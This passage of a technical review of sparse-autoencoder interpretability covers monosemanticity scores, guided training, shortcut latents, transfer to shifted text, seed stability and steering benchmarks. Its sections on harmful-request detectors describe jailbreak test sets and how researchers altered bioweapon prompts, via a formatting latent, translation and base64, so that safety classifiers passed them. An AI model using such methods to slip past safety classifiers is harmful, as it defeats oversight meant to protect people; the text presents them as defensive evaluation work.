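| Privacy (24 labels) | ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Privacy (24 labels) | guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
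| Average | ordinary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Average | guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The averages give each dataset equal weight. If each of the 26 concepts counted equally, as in the formula, the averages would be about 0.28 and 0.61.

The reserved latent was the root of the tree for every concept, so the added loss put each concept in its intended latent. The reserved latents also separated positives from negatives more clearly than the ordinary SAE's best latents, with an average rank correlation between activation and label of 0.59, compared with 0.18. In one privacy example, the username "20jey.malov", the guided SAE's username latent fired but its email latent did not. The ordinary SAE's username and email latents either both fired or both stayed inactive. Some overlap remained between related labels, such as first and last names.

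Härle and colleagues report that the ordinary SAE needed about 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single latent, and more than 750 for IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers. However, they call the 41 "features" in one place and "nodes" in another. If 41 counts all the nodes in a tree, including leaves, the tree has only 20 tests. Some of those may use the same latent twice, so the number of latents could be 20 or fewer.

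The published scores also show that the ordinary SAE had plenty of information about the concepts. By the formula for the global part, the average accuracy of the growing tree is $a_0 + 1 - \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}}$, which is 0.94 for the ordinary SAE and 0.96 for the guided one. The benefit of guided training is therefore that it concentrates most of the information about a concept in one latent, and someone willing to use many latents would have gained little from it.

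A guided latent can detect toxicity well while other latents in the SAE also represent it. With the reserved latent removed, the guided SAE's next-best latent still had an average accuracy of about 0.71, slightly better than the best latent in the ordinary SAE.

### Why a score of 0.27 is hard to interpret

The ordinary SAE's average of 0.27 is only 0.02 above what an SAE would score if none of its latents had any information about the concept. On balanced held-out data, such an SAE has a root accuracy of 0.5. Removing the root latent doesn't lower accuracy, so the local part is 0. Adding latents doesn't raise it, so the global part is 1. The score is therefore $0.5 \times (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25$.

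The ordinary SAE therefore scores only 0.02 above an SAE with no information about the concept, while the guided one scores 0.27 above it. Härle and colleagues' claim that guidance roughly doubles the score understates the difference, because the doubling is measured from zero rather than from this baseline. The baseline also depends on the balance of the data. If only 10% of the texts are positive, a tree that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.9 and a score of 0.45.

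An SAE can score below 0.25, which is what an SAE with no information about the concept would score on a balanced test. Härle and colleagues tested a public SAE for Llama-3-8B on the privacy labels, and it scored 0.24, although its best latents had an average accuracy of 0.64. Accuracy averaged 0.96 as its trees grew, and this large gain over the single latents lowered the global part of the score to 0.68.

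The harmonic mean of the local and global parts avoids this because it is zero whenever either part is zero. With it, the French-city score would be 0.26 instead of 0.39. Härle and colleagues tried the harmonic mean and got averages of 0.03 for the ordinary SAE and 0.38 for the guided one. They preferred the ordinary mean because the harmonic mean changes sharply when one part is close to zero, where small differences may be noise.

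The FMS also penalizes duplicate latents, and the harmonic mean makes this worse. Suppose an SAE has two identical latents that fire on every text about a French city and on nothing else. Each is perfectly monosemantic, but removing one doesn't reduce accuracy because the other still fires on the same texts. The local part is therefore 0, so the FMS is 0.5 with the ordinary mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. If the SAE had only one of the two latents, the FMS would be 1 with either mean.

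This happens because FMS also penalises duplicate latents, which Zhang and Wang treat as a separate problem from a lack of monosemanticity. They measure duplication by looking for latents with nearly identical decoder directions. A builder who finds that the local part of FMS is low can check for duplication by comparing the decoder directions of the root latent and the next-best one.

The local part can also be low because certain words often accompany the concept. In the guided SAE, the second-best latent for toxicity fired only on swear words and similar terms, and the third-best for Shakespeare fired on words such as "shall". Each classifies many texts correctly without duplicating the reserved latent, so removing the reserved latent lowers accuracy less. The local part therefore depends partly on how many such words the dataset contains.

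For these reasons, the separate parts are more useful than the combined score. The root accuracy measures how good the best single latent is, and the growth in accuracy measures how much a larger rule could improve on it. An FMS for shuffled labels would give a baseline for the same data, but Härle and colleagues plotted only the accuracies.

### An unusually dense SAE

The ordinary SAE in the main comparison was a weak baseline. It kept 2,048 of its 24,576 latents active on every token, so the average latent fired on one token in 12. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained kept 80 to 320 active, out of 73,728 or 131,072. Because the ordinary SAE's latents were under so little pressure to specialise, they are probably less specific than those of most SAEs.

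The ordinary SAEs also reconstructed the model's activations poorly. One way to measure this is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains, where 1 means no loss. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.81, depending on the dataset, and the public SAE scored 0.991. Härle and colleagues had trained their own SAEs only on the three small datasets, while the public SAE's training data contained 8.5 billion tokens of general text.

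The public SAE is therefore a better baseline. Härle and colleagues also fine-tuned it with the guided loss, which takes only a few million tokens. The table gives the FMS in each case.

| Concept | Ordinary, from scratch | Guided, from scratch | Public SAE | Public SAE, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
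| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

On toxicity, the public SAE did better than the guided SAE, even though it was trained without labels. Fine-tuning the public SAE raised its score on all three datasets, but only by 0.07 to 0.09. Guided training from scratch gave the best scores for style and privacy, and fine-tuning gave the best score for toxicity. The SAEs differ in training data and reconstruction quality as well as in guidance, so the table can't show which approach is better in general.

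The paper's comparison of the two approaches is misleading. The paper lists the public SAE's scores as those of guided training from scratch and concludes that fine-tuning produces more monosemantic latents. But an appendix gives the same scores for the public SAE before any guidance, so the comparison actually shows the effect of adding guidance to a finished SAE.

### The cost in labels and reconstruction

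Fine-tuning made the public SAE's reconstructions worse. The next-token score fell from 0.991 to about 0.977 for toxicity and style, and to 0.897 for the privacy labels, where the squared error also rose from 0.002 to 0.008. Reconstructions may have worsened more for privacy because fine-tuning reserved 24 latents for it instead of one. A shorter run on the privacy data, with 25 passes instead of 100, kept the next-token score at 0.950 and still reached an FMS of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the longer run.

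In training from scratch, guidance doubled the squared error on the privacy data, from 0.131 to 0.264, raised it by about a quarter on toxicity, and made almost no difference on style. Next-token scores, however, improved by about 0.1 on privacy and style and hardly changed on toxicity.

On a standard test of how well single latents detect other concepts, the guided and ordinary SAEs differed by at most 0.012, so guidance for one concept did not seem to harm the latents for others. With guidance, the measured fraction for feature absorption rose from 0.34 to 0.61 on toxicity and from 0.06 to 0.41 on privacy. Härle and colleagues mark higher values as better, but if these are raw absorption rates, guidance made absorption much worse.

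Both kinds of SAE require labels. With an ordinary SAE, a builder uses them to find the best latent after training. A guided SAE needs them before training, and adding a concept later means training again. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical. Someone who only wants to detect French cities can train a dense probe on the same labels and leave the SAE unchanged. A guided latent makes more sense for someone who also wants the concept to be part of the SAE's reconstruction, with its own decoder direction for steering.

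### Scores based on activation patterns

FMS evaluates a latent against one labelled concept at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how differently a latent responds to several labelled classes. Its score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over all the latents in a layer. The distance is 0 if a latent's activations have the same distribution in every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Across five datasets, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.43 to 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.45 to 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

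Part of this increase comes from how the score works. A latent gets a perfect 1 if all its activations come from a single class, so a latent that fires only once in the dataset also scores 1. Such latents are common in a sparse SAE, whereas the model's neurons are rarely inactive. A latent also scores highly if it fires weakly on sports news, more strongly on business news and most strongly on science news. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic because the strength of its activation indicates the topic, but no single threshold would separate business news from the other two.

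Labelled data limit both scores to concepts that somebody has thought to label. The MonoSemanticity score (MS), from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), needs no concept labels. It measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike according to a separate image model, the encoder. If $\tilde{a}_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, then

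$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}\tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j}.$$

Suppose a latent fires at 1 on two photographs of dogs and at 0.5 on one of a car. If the dog photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the car photograph, the score is $(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. Without the car, it would be 0.9. A large human study gave evidence that the score agrees with people's judgements. Sparser and wider SAEs scored higher. The paper leaves a version for text to future work.

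Duplicate latents don't lower this score, because they fire on the same images and get the same score. But the score doesn't measure coverage. In a version for text, the Paris latent might score very well because texts about Paris resemble one another, even though it misses 60 of the 100 texts about French cities.

MS also depends heavily on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compared three encoders in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average similarity between two random images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. MS scores followed the same order, and CLIP always gave the highest. A high MS may therefore mean only that the encoder gives all images similar embeddings.

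Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses neither labels nor an encoder. For each image, it lists every latent whose activation is above that latent's average in the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A latent's score is the average similarity of pairs of images on which it is active. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the rank correlation between this score and MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. Where they disagreed, the new score sometimes looked more sensible. For example, it ranked a latent that fired on animals, textures, boats and food lower than MS did.

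The new score has its own bias, because it measures the similarity of the contexts in which a latent fires. A latent for bird wings will score high, since wings appear with beaks and feathers. A latent for the colour red could respond to nothing else and still score low, because red cars, apples and dresses have little else in common. The score also depends on sparsity. If every image has ten active latents, two images that share only the latent under test have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active latents, it is 1/127, or less than 0.01. Filus and Pokuciński tested only image models and models that combine images with text, so how well the score works for language models is unknown.

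An average that counts all latents equally also makes an SAE look better than it is for explaining the model's typical activations. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. The ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation in the median SAE and more than 30% in some SAEs. The dominant latents were harder to describe and more likely to have near-duplicates. Their score, DAME, takes dominance into account and uses a language model to describe each latent and test the description on new inputs.

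### How much a random decoder scores

These scores, like the accuracy of a single latent, need to be compared with those from partly random SAEs. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAEs with a random, fixed decoder as the control for SAEs trained on two models of satellite data, AlphaEarth and Tessera. It reports MS and a geographic version, GeoMS, which measures whether the places where a latent is active are close together.

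On both scores, a latent that is equally active everywhere gets the average similarity of all pairs rather than zero, so the last column of the table shows only the part of each score above that average.

| Model and score | Equally active everywhere | Random decoder | Trained SAEs | Random decoder's share of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEarth, MS | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.463–0.472 | 83–87% |
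| AlphaEarth, GeoMS | 0.008 | 0.102 | 0.125–0.144 | 69–81% |
| Tessera, MS | 0.262 | 0.392 | 0.460–0.466 | 64–66% |
| Tessera, GeoMS | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.095–0.118 | 50–63% |

Every trained SAE had a higher average score than every SAE with a random decoder, so learning the decoder does affect the scores. But at least half of the gain, and up to 87%, came without a learned decoder. The best latent in each SAE is an even less reliable guide, because the highest scores of trained and random decoders often overlapped. A few high-scoring latents are therefore not enough to show that an SAE learned good directions.

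A simpler measure did not separate trained latents from latents with a random decoder. The study counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent could detect with an AUC of at least 0.65. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the trained latents in one SAE design matched at most one group, compared with 89% of the latents with a random decoder. Most latents matched none. Latents that rarely fire match few groups whether or not they are meaningful. A latent that never fires outside a group must fire on at least 30% of the group's pixels to reach an AUC of 0.65, but with 16 of 1,024 latents active on each pixel, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels.

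The median raw AlphaEarth dimension matched 12 groups, so the raw dimensions were far less specific than the latents. But the dimensions chosen to represent each group detected it better than the chosen latents did, with an average AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.75. Selecting latents for specificity alone would therefore have produced worse detectors than using the raw dimensions.

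## Checking the representation for shortcuts and failures on new data

A rule can score well on held-out texts and still depend on something other than the concept. These texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so an irrelevant difference between positives and negatives appears in both. Comparing the rule with shuffled labels doesn't reveal this, because the irrelevant difference does predict the labels.

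A builder can look for such problems in four steps:

1. Read the texts on which each latent in the rule fires.
2. Remove suspicious latents and refit the rule.
3. Test the rule on texts of a different kind.
4. Repeat the search with another SAE.

### Reading what each latent fires on

A shortcut is a latent that predicts the labels in one dataset for a reason unrelated to the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one when classifying texts as written by ChatGPT or by people. Latent 105150 distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Their probes used only the last token of each text, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts.

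The size of such a difference can be estimated from the AUC. If a latent either fires or stays silent, and it fires on a share $r_+$ of the positives and $r_-$ of the negatives, then

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(r_+ - r_-).$$

An AUC of 0.82 therefore corresponds to a gap of 64 percentage points between the two groups.

The dense probe had learned the same shortcut. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The fault was in the dataset, so switching to a dense probe would not have avoided it.

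They list other suspicious latents from the same collection of datasets. One fires on strings of numbers and identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. Another fires on questions, particularly those beginning with "Why?", and identified questions about causes with an AUC of 0.95. It's debatable whether the second is a shortcut. Many questions about causes begin with "why", so the latent would work on similar questions, but it might miss "What made the bridge collapse?"

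Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found a shortcut while building a detector for harmful requests. One of their best latents seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, because all the harmful ones were instructions. The team doubts it would have noticed the shortcut using only dense probes, unless it had read through the data.

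For a single latent or a shallow tree, the builder can read examples of text that activates each latent in the rule. This takes longer for a weighted set of 128 latents, so the builder should start with those that contribute most to the scores on average. The examples should include general text from outside the dataset. In a collection of travel guides, a latent for opening hours may fire only on pages about cities, so the builder could mistake it for a latent about cities until they see it fire on a dentist's website.

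### Removing latents and refitting

After finding a latent that may track a shortcut, the builder can set its activations to zero and fit the rule again. Refitting is necessary because each weight depends on the other latents. In a tree, removing a latent also means regrowing every test below it. The builder then has to read the new rule, since it may use a second latent for the same shortcut.

Bricken and colleagues removed the latent for academic formatting, which their classifier had treated as a sign of harmless prompts. The refitted classifier did worse on most of their synthetic datasets and about equally well on prompts written by people, which are the better guide here. Several of the synthetic datasets contained the same irrelevant correlation, so removing the shortcut lowered the scores on them. The lower scores therefore don't show that the latent was useful for recognising dangerous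 requests.

Bricken and colleagues also exploited this shortcut by altering harmful prompts to activate the formatting latent. The classifier then labelled almost all of them harmless, and a classifier on the raw activations made the same mistake. Alterations based on the raw-activation classifier's largest weights were much less effective against either classifier. Readable latents therefore make a weakness easier to find for both the detector's builder and anyone who wants to evade it.

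Correcting the data is often better than correcting the rule. For example, the builder could make every text end in the same way, or add harmless instructions and harmful questions to the training set. This also helps dense probes, whereas deleting a latent does not. But correcting the data requires texts that separate the shortcut from the concept, and these may be hard to get.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, thinks SAEs are most promising in such cases. His example is a classifier that infers people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues removed gender-related latents without needing biographies that separated gender from profession. But researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems,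 though he still thinks the argument for it is sound.

### Testing on a different kind of text

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the concept stays the same. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under this kind of shift on eight datasets. For grammar and logical entailment, they used existing collections of more extreme examples. For three tasks about whether a text contains a particular phrase, they translated the texts. For three tasks about historical figures, they changed how the names were written or used cartoon characters instead. They trained the probes on the original data and tested them on 300 shifted examples per task.

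The SAE probes often did worse than dense logistic regression. In an earlier version of the experiment, Subhash and Josh found that most differences were within the margin of error, but the SAE probes did much worse on the translated texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "control group" in English with an AUC of 1, but did not fire on its Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the SAEs' training data, which was mostly English.

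Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. By the formula above, 0.64 corresponds to a gap of 28 percentage points between positives and negatives. The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire at all on the French one.

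This counts as a failure if the concept is any mention of a living room, because the latent then covers only part of it. If the concept is just the English phrase "living room", the latent should not fire on French texts.

#### From eight latents to one

The drop could also have come from shortcuts among the other latents in the rule. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly and built a rule from the eight latents with the largest mean differences. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance, taking the planned shift into account. They then removed the least relevant latents until only one remained. These are the eight latents for "living room", from most to least relevant.

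| Latent's description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---:|---:|
| living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
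| laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment. For the third task, recognising politicians, it almost certainly lowered the AUC by 0.077. The main text of the paper calls this change an "increase", but it also concludes that the task needs all eight latents. The caption of the results figure says that only two of the three datasets improved, and the appendix says that pruning failed for politicians.

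The gains are small. For "living room", the rule with eight latents must have had an AUC of about 0.62 in French, so pruning recovered very little of the loss. A gain of 0.024 could be noise, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.64 is about 0.03 with 300 test texts, half of them positive. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts were not the main problem and that the latents themselves did not transfer.

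The table also shows the risk of pruning latents by their descriptions. The latent for laboratory equipment was ranked last but had the highest AUC in French, though its lead over the living-room latent is well within the margin of error. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the laboratory latent's description may be wrong or that the French test set may have its own shortcut.

If the concept is meant to include other languages, the remedy is to add texts in those languages to the training set and search for latents again. The SAE may have a separate latent for the French phrase. A weighted set or a tree could use it alongside the English one, whereas a one-feature representation would need a single latent that responds to both phrases.

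### A case where latents transferred better

Bricken and colleagues found the opposite in their study of prompts about bioweapons. They translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and converted prompts into formats such as base64, which encodes data as text. On these prompts, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the classifier on raw activations had 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. For example, the raw-activation classifier changed its answer to a harmless question about pneumonia when it was written in text-message spelling, while the latent classifier still labelled the question harmless.

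The studies differ in ways that could explain this. A classifier for a broad topic such as dangerous biology can use many latents, some of which may respond to the topic in any language, while a rule for one phrase depends mostly on one latent. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on extra biology text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used public SAEs trained on general text. Maximum pooling may also have weakened the raw-activation classifier.

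Subhash and Josh add that the result comes from a single dataset and is reported without a margin of error. It is reasonable evidence that a set of latents can recognise a topic in unfamiliar languages and formats, but the advantage over dense probes might disappear with a better baseline.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful intent in requests to a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. Some requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply despite its safety training. Others came with instructions that made them harmless, such as asking only for the number of words in a harmful request. The jailbreaks and instructions in the test set did not appear in training.

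Dense probes were almost perfect even on the shifted data and transferred better than rules with a few latents. The team had expected the reverse because they thought a small rule would ignore minor shortcuts. The best single latent did worse than the dense probes, although it came close in some cases after the team had trained the SAE further on chat conversations. SAE probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on the original kind of data but lost more accuracy on the shifted data than the dense probes did, so a builder who looked only at the validation score would have concluded that five latents were enough.

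Maximum pooling helped only slightly here. The team suggests that the model collects the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn, so other tokens would add little. This may be another reason the team's results differ from those of Bricken and colleagues.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find the question-mark shortcut and several formatting differences, and had removed both from the data before training any of the probes. If they hadn't, the dense probes might have learned the shortcuts and transferred less well. They acknowledge this, but think they could have found the shortcuts by other means given more time.

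The researchers are unsure why the latents did worse than dense probes. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, which would favour dense probes, or the model may have the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. The SAE also lost some relevant information, since dense probes did slightly worse on its reconstructions than on the original activations.

Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not have won. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that hypothesis may be false however good the latents are. He thinks a fairer test would have a person choose which latents to allow or exclude. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, so the gap still counts against SAEs as a practical tool. The team made SAE research a lower priority after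 this project, but says it also based the decision on negative results from other groups.

### Repeating the search with another SAE

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. To test how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

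SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents, while SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower in larger SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher between ReLU SAEs than between Top-K SAEs.

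A latent without a match can still be meaningful. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. On average, though, latents found in more of the SAEs had more accurate descriptions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another SAE. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study partly because the SAEs were smaller and the encoder directions did not have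 to match.

The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and parts of words. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. An unstable latent in a rule for French cities is therefore worth checking, because it may be responding to spelling.

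The unstable latents' directions together covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often capture the same information but divide it differently among their latents.

Whether two latents match also depends on whether one compares their decoder directions or their activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and fire in exact proportion. A detector relies on activations, so its builder should compare those on relevant texts.

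The method allows partial matches between the latents of two SAEs. It distributes each latent's total squared activation among the latents of the other SAE, favouring those that fire on the same tokens. In a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different SAEs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activation to the second, but this share made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The second latent therefore closely matches the first but also covers other things. The results changed with the topic of the stories, so a match on one collection of texts may not hold on another.

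### What a new SAE does to each kind of rule

Differences between SAEs trained with different seeds don't affect a detector that keeps using the same SAE. They matter when someone replaces the SAE or claims that particular latents are the model's own units for a concept. The table shows how often such a claim would hold for an SAE trained with another seed if latents reappeared independently at the average rates above.

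| Study | One named latent reappears | Three named latents all reappear | Expected number reappearing out of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 3% | 5 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 42% | 7% | 7 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 75% | 42% | 12 |

An ordered tree is even more fragile because the same latents must also appear in the same order. In the French-city example, resampling the texts changed the second test in about a quarter of cases. If a new SAE changed it as often, the chance of getting the same three tests in the same order would fall from 42% to about 32%.

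These averages are a poor guide to any particular rule, because most latents in the GPT-2 study were either very stable or very unstable. If each of three latents reappears in at least 95% of SAEs, all three reappear together in at least 85%, whether or not their absences are related. The stability of the latents a rule uses is therefore worth measuring.

A rule can still work when a new SAE lacks one of its latents, though it may be less accurate. Suppose a new SAE had the Paris and France latents but no cities latent, and the other two fired as before. A refitted weighted set and a regrown tree would both accept a text if either latent fired, and their accuracy would fall from 91.5% to 76%. In practice, the new SAE would probably have other latents covering some of the same information as the cities latent. A weighted set can combine these easily, a tree may need extra tests, and a single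 latent can't combine them.

Results from Choi and colleagues suggest that a new SAE often has different latents that classify about as well as the old ones. For each of their seven methods, the average AUC over 113 language tasks had a standard deviation of less than 0.005 across three seeds, both with one latent and with five. An average over so many tasks can hide larger changes for a single concept.

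Their own method gave an average similarity of 0.84 between matched decoder directions across two image models and two small language models. This was about 18% higher than the average for six SAE designs, but only 2% higher than the best of them. The activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78, 13% higher than with the best SAE design. The method takes more computation to train, and they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

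More consistent latents can also be narrower. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while the new method had five, for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. The five would be less useful to someone who wanted a single latent for beer bottles, even if they all reappeared every time.

To check a rule, the builder repeats the shortlisting, fitting and choice of settings on SAEs trained from different seeds, then compares the test scores and counts how many texts change label. Similar scores and labels support the detector even if the latents differ. They support a claim about particular latents only if those latents also reappear. Public SAEs may not be independent enough for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between them may overstate how stable a latent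 is.

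## Testing the representation by changing the model's activations

A latent can detect a concept on every kind of text and still have no effect on what the model writes. The model may compute the concept at that layer and never use it, or it may use another direction that correlates with the latent. Comparing activations with labels can't show whether the latent affects the output, so the builder has to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for "short". Changing activations is also useful for controlling the output. Adding a vector to the activations for this purpose is called steering, and it can make a model write about French cities or stop writing about them.

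### Zeroing, scaling and raising latents

An SAE reconstructs the activation vector imperfectly, so replacing $x$ with the reconstruction would change the model's behaviour even if the builder edited no latents. The usual solution is to choose new activations $z'_i$ for a group $S$ of latents and add only the difference to the original vector:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in S}(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Whatever the SAE failed to capture then stays as it was.

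There are several ways to choose $z'_i$. Zero-ablation sets it to 0. Mean-ablation, which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also uses, sets it to the latent's average on the task. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot control, multiplies each activation by a factor, which weakens the latent if below 1 and strengthens it if above 1. Scaling can't introduce a concept because a latent at zero stays at zero. To introduce one, the builder has to add a fixed amount to the latent or clamp it (hold it at a chosen value on every token).

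Absorption can make zeroing misleading. Setting the France latent to zero has no effect on a text about Paris, because the latent is already zero there. Someone who tested only that latent might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that Paris is in France.

The builder should measure both the change in the concept and the damage to the model's other behavior. A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so a random vector of the same length is a useful control.

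### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues measured detection and steering on the same 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the score 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

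| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activation vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent with the best AUC on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
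| Dense linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The dense probe is among the best detectors but has the lowest steering score in the table. Choosing the latent by its AUC greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. For every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

The concepts came from the latents' automatic descriptions, so a latent with a wrong description can score badly even if it strongly and consistently affects the output.

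### Choosing a latent by its effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the problem is often the choice of latent. They distinguish latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that promote particular tokens in the output. To predict which tokens a latent promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation vector into next-token scores, then take the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

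The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score is high if strongly raising the latent makes a token from the list a likely continuation of the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Computing the output score takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled texts.

In two Gemma 2 models, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores, and latents in late layers tended to have high output scores. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Raising its activation moderately had little effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When its activation was raised by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence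 about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
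| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

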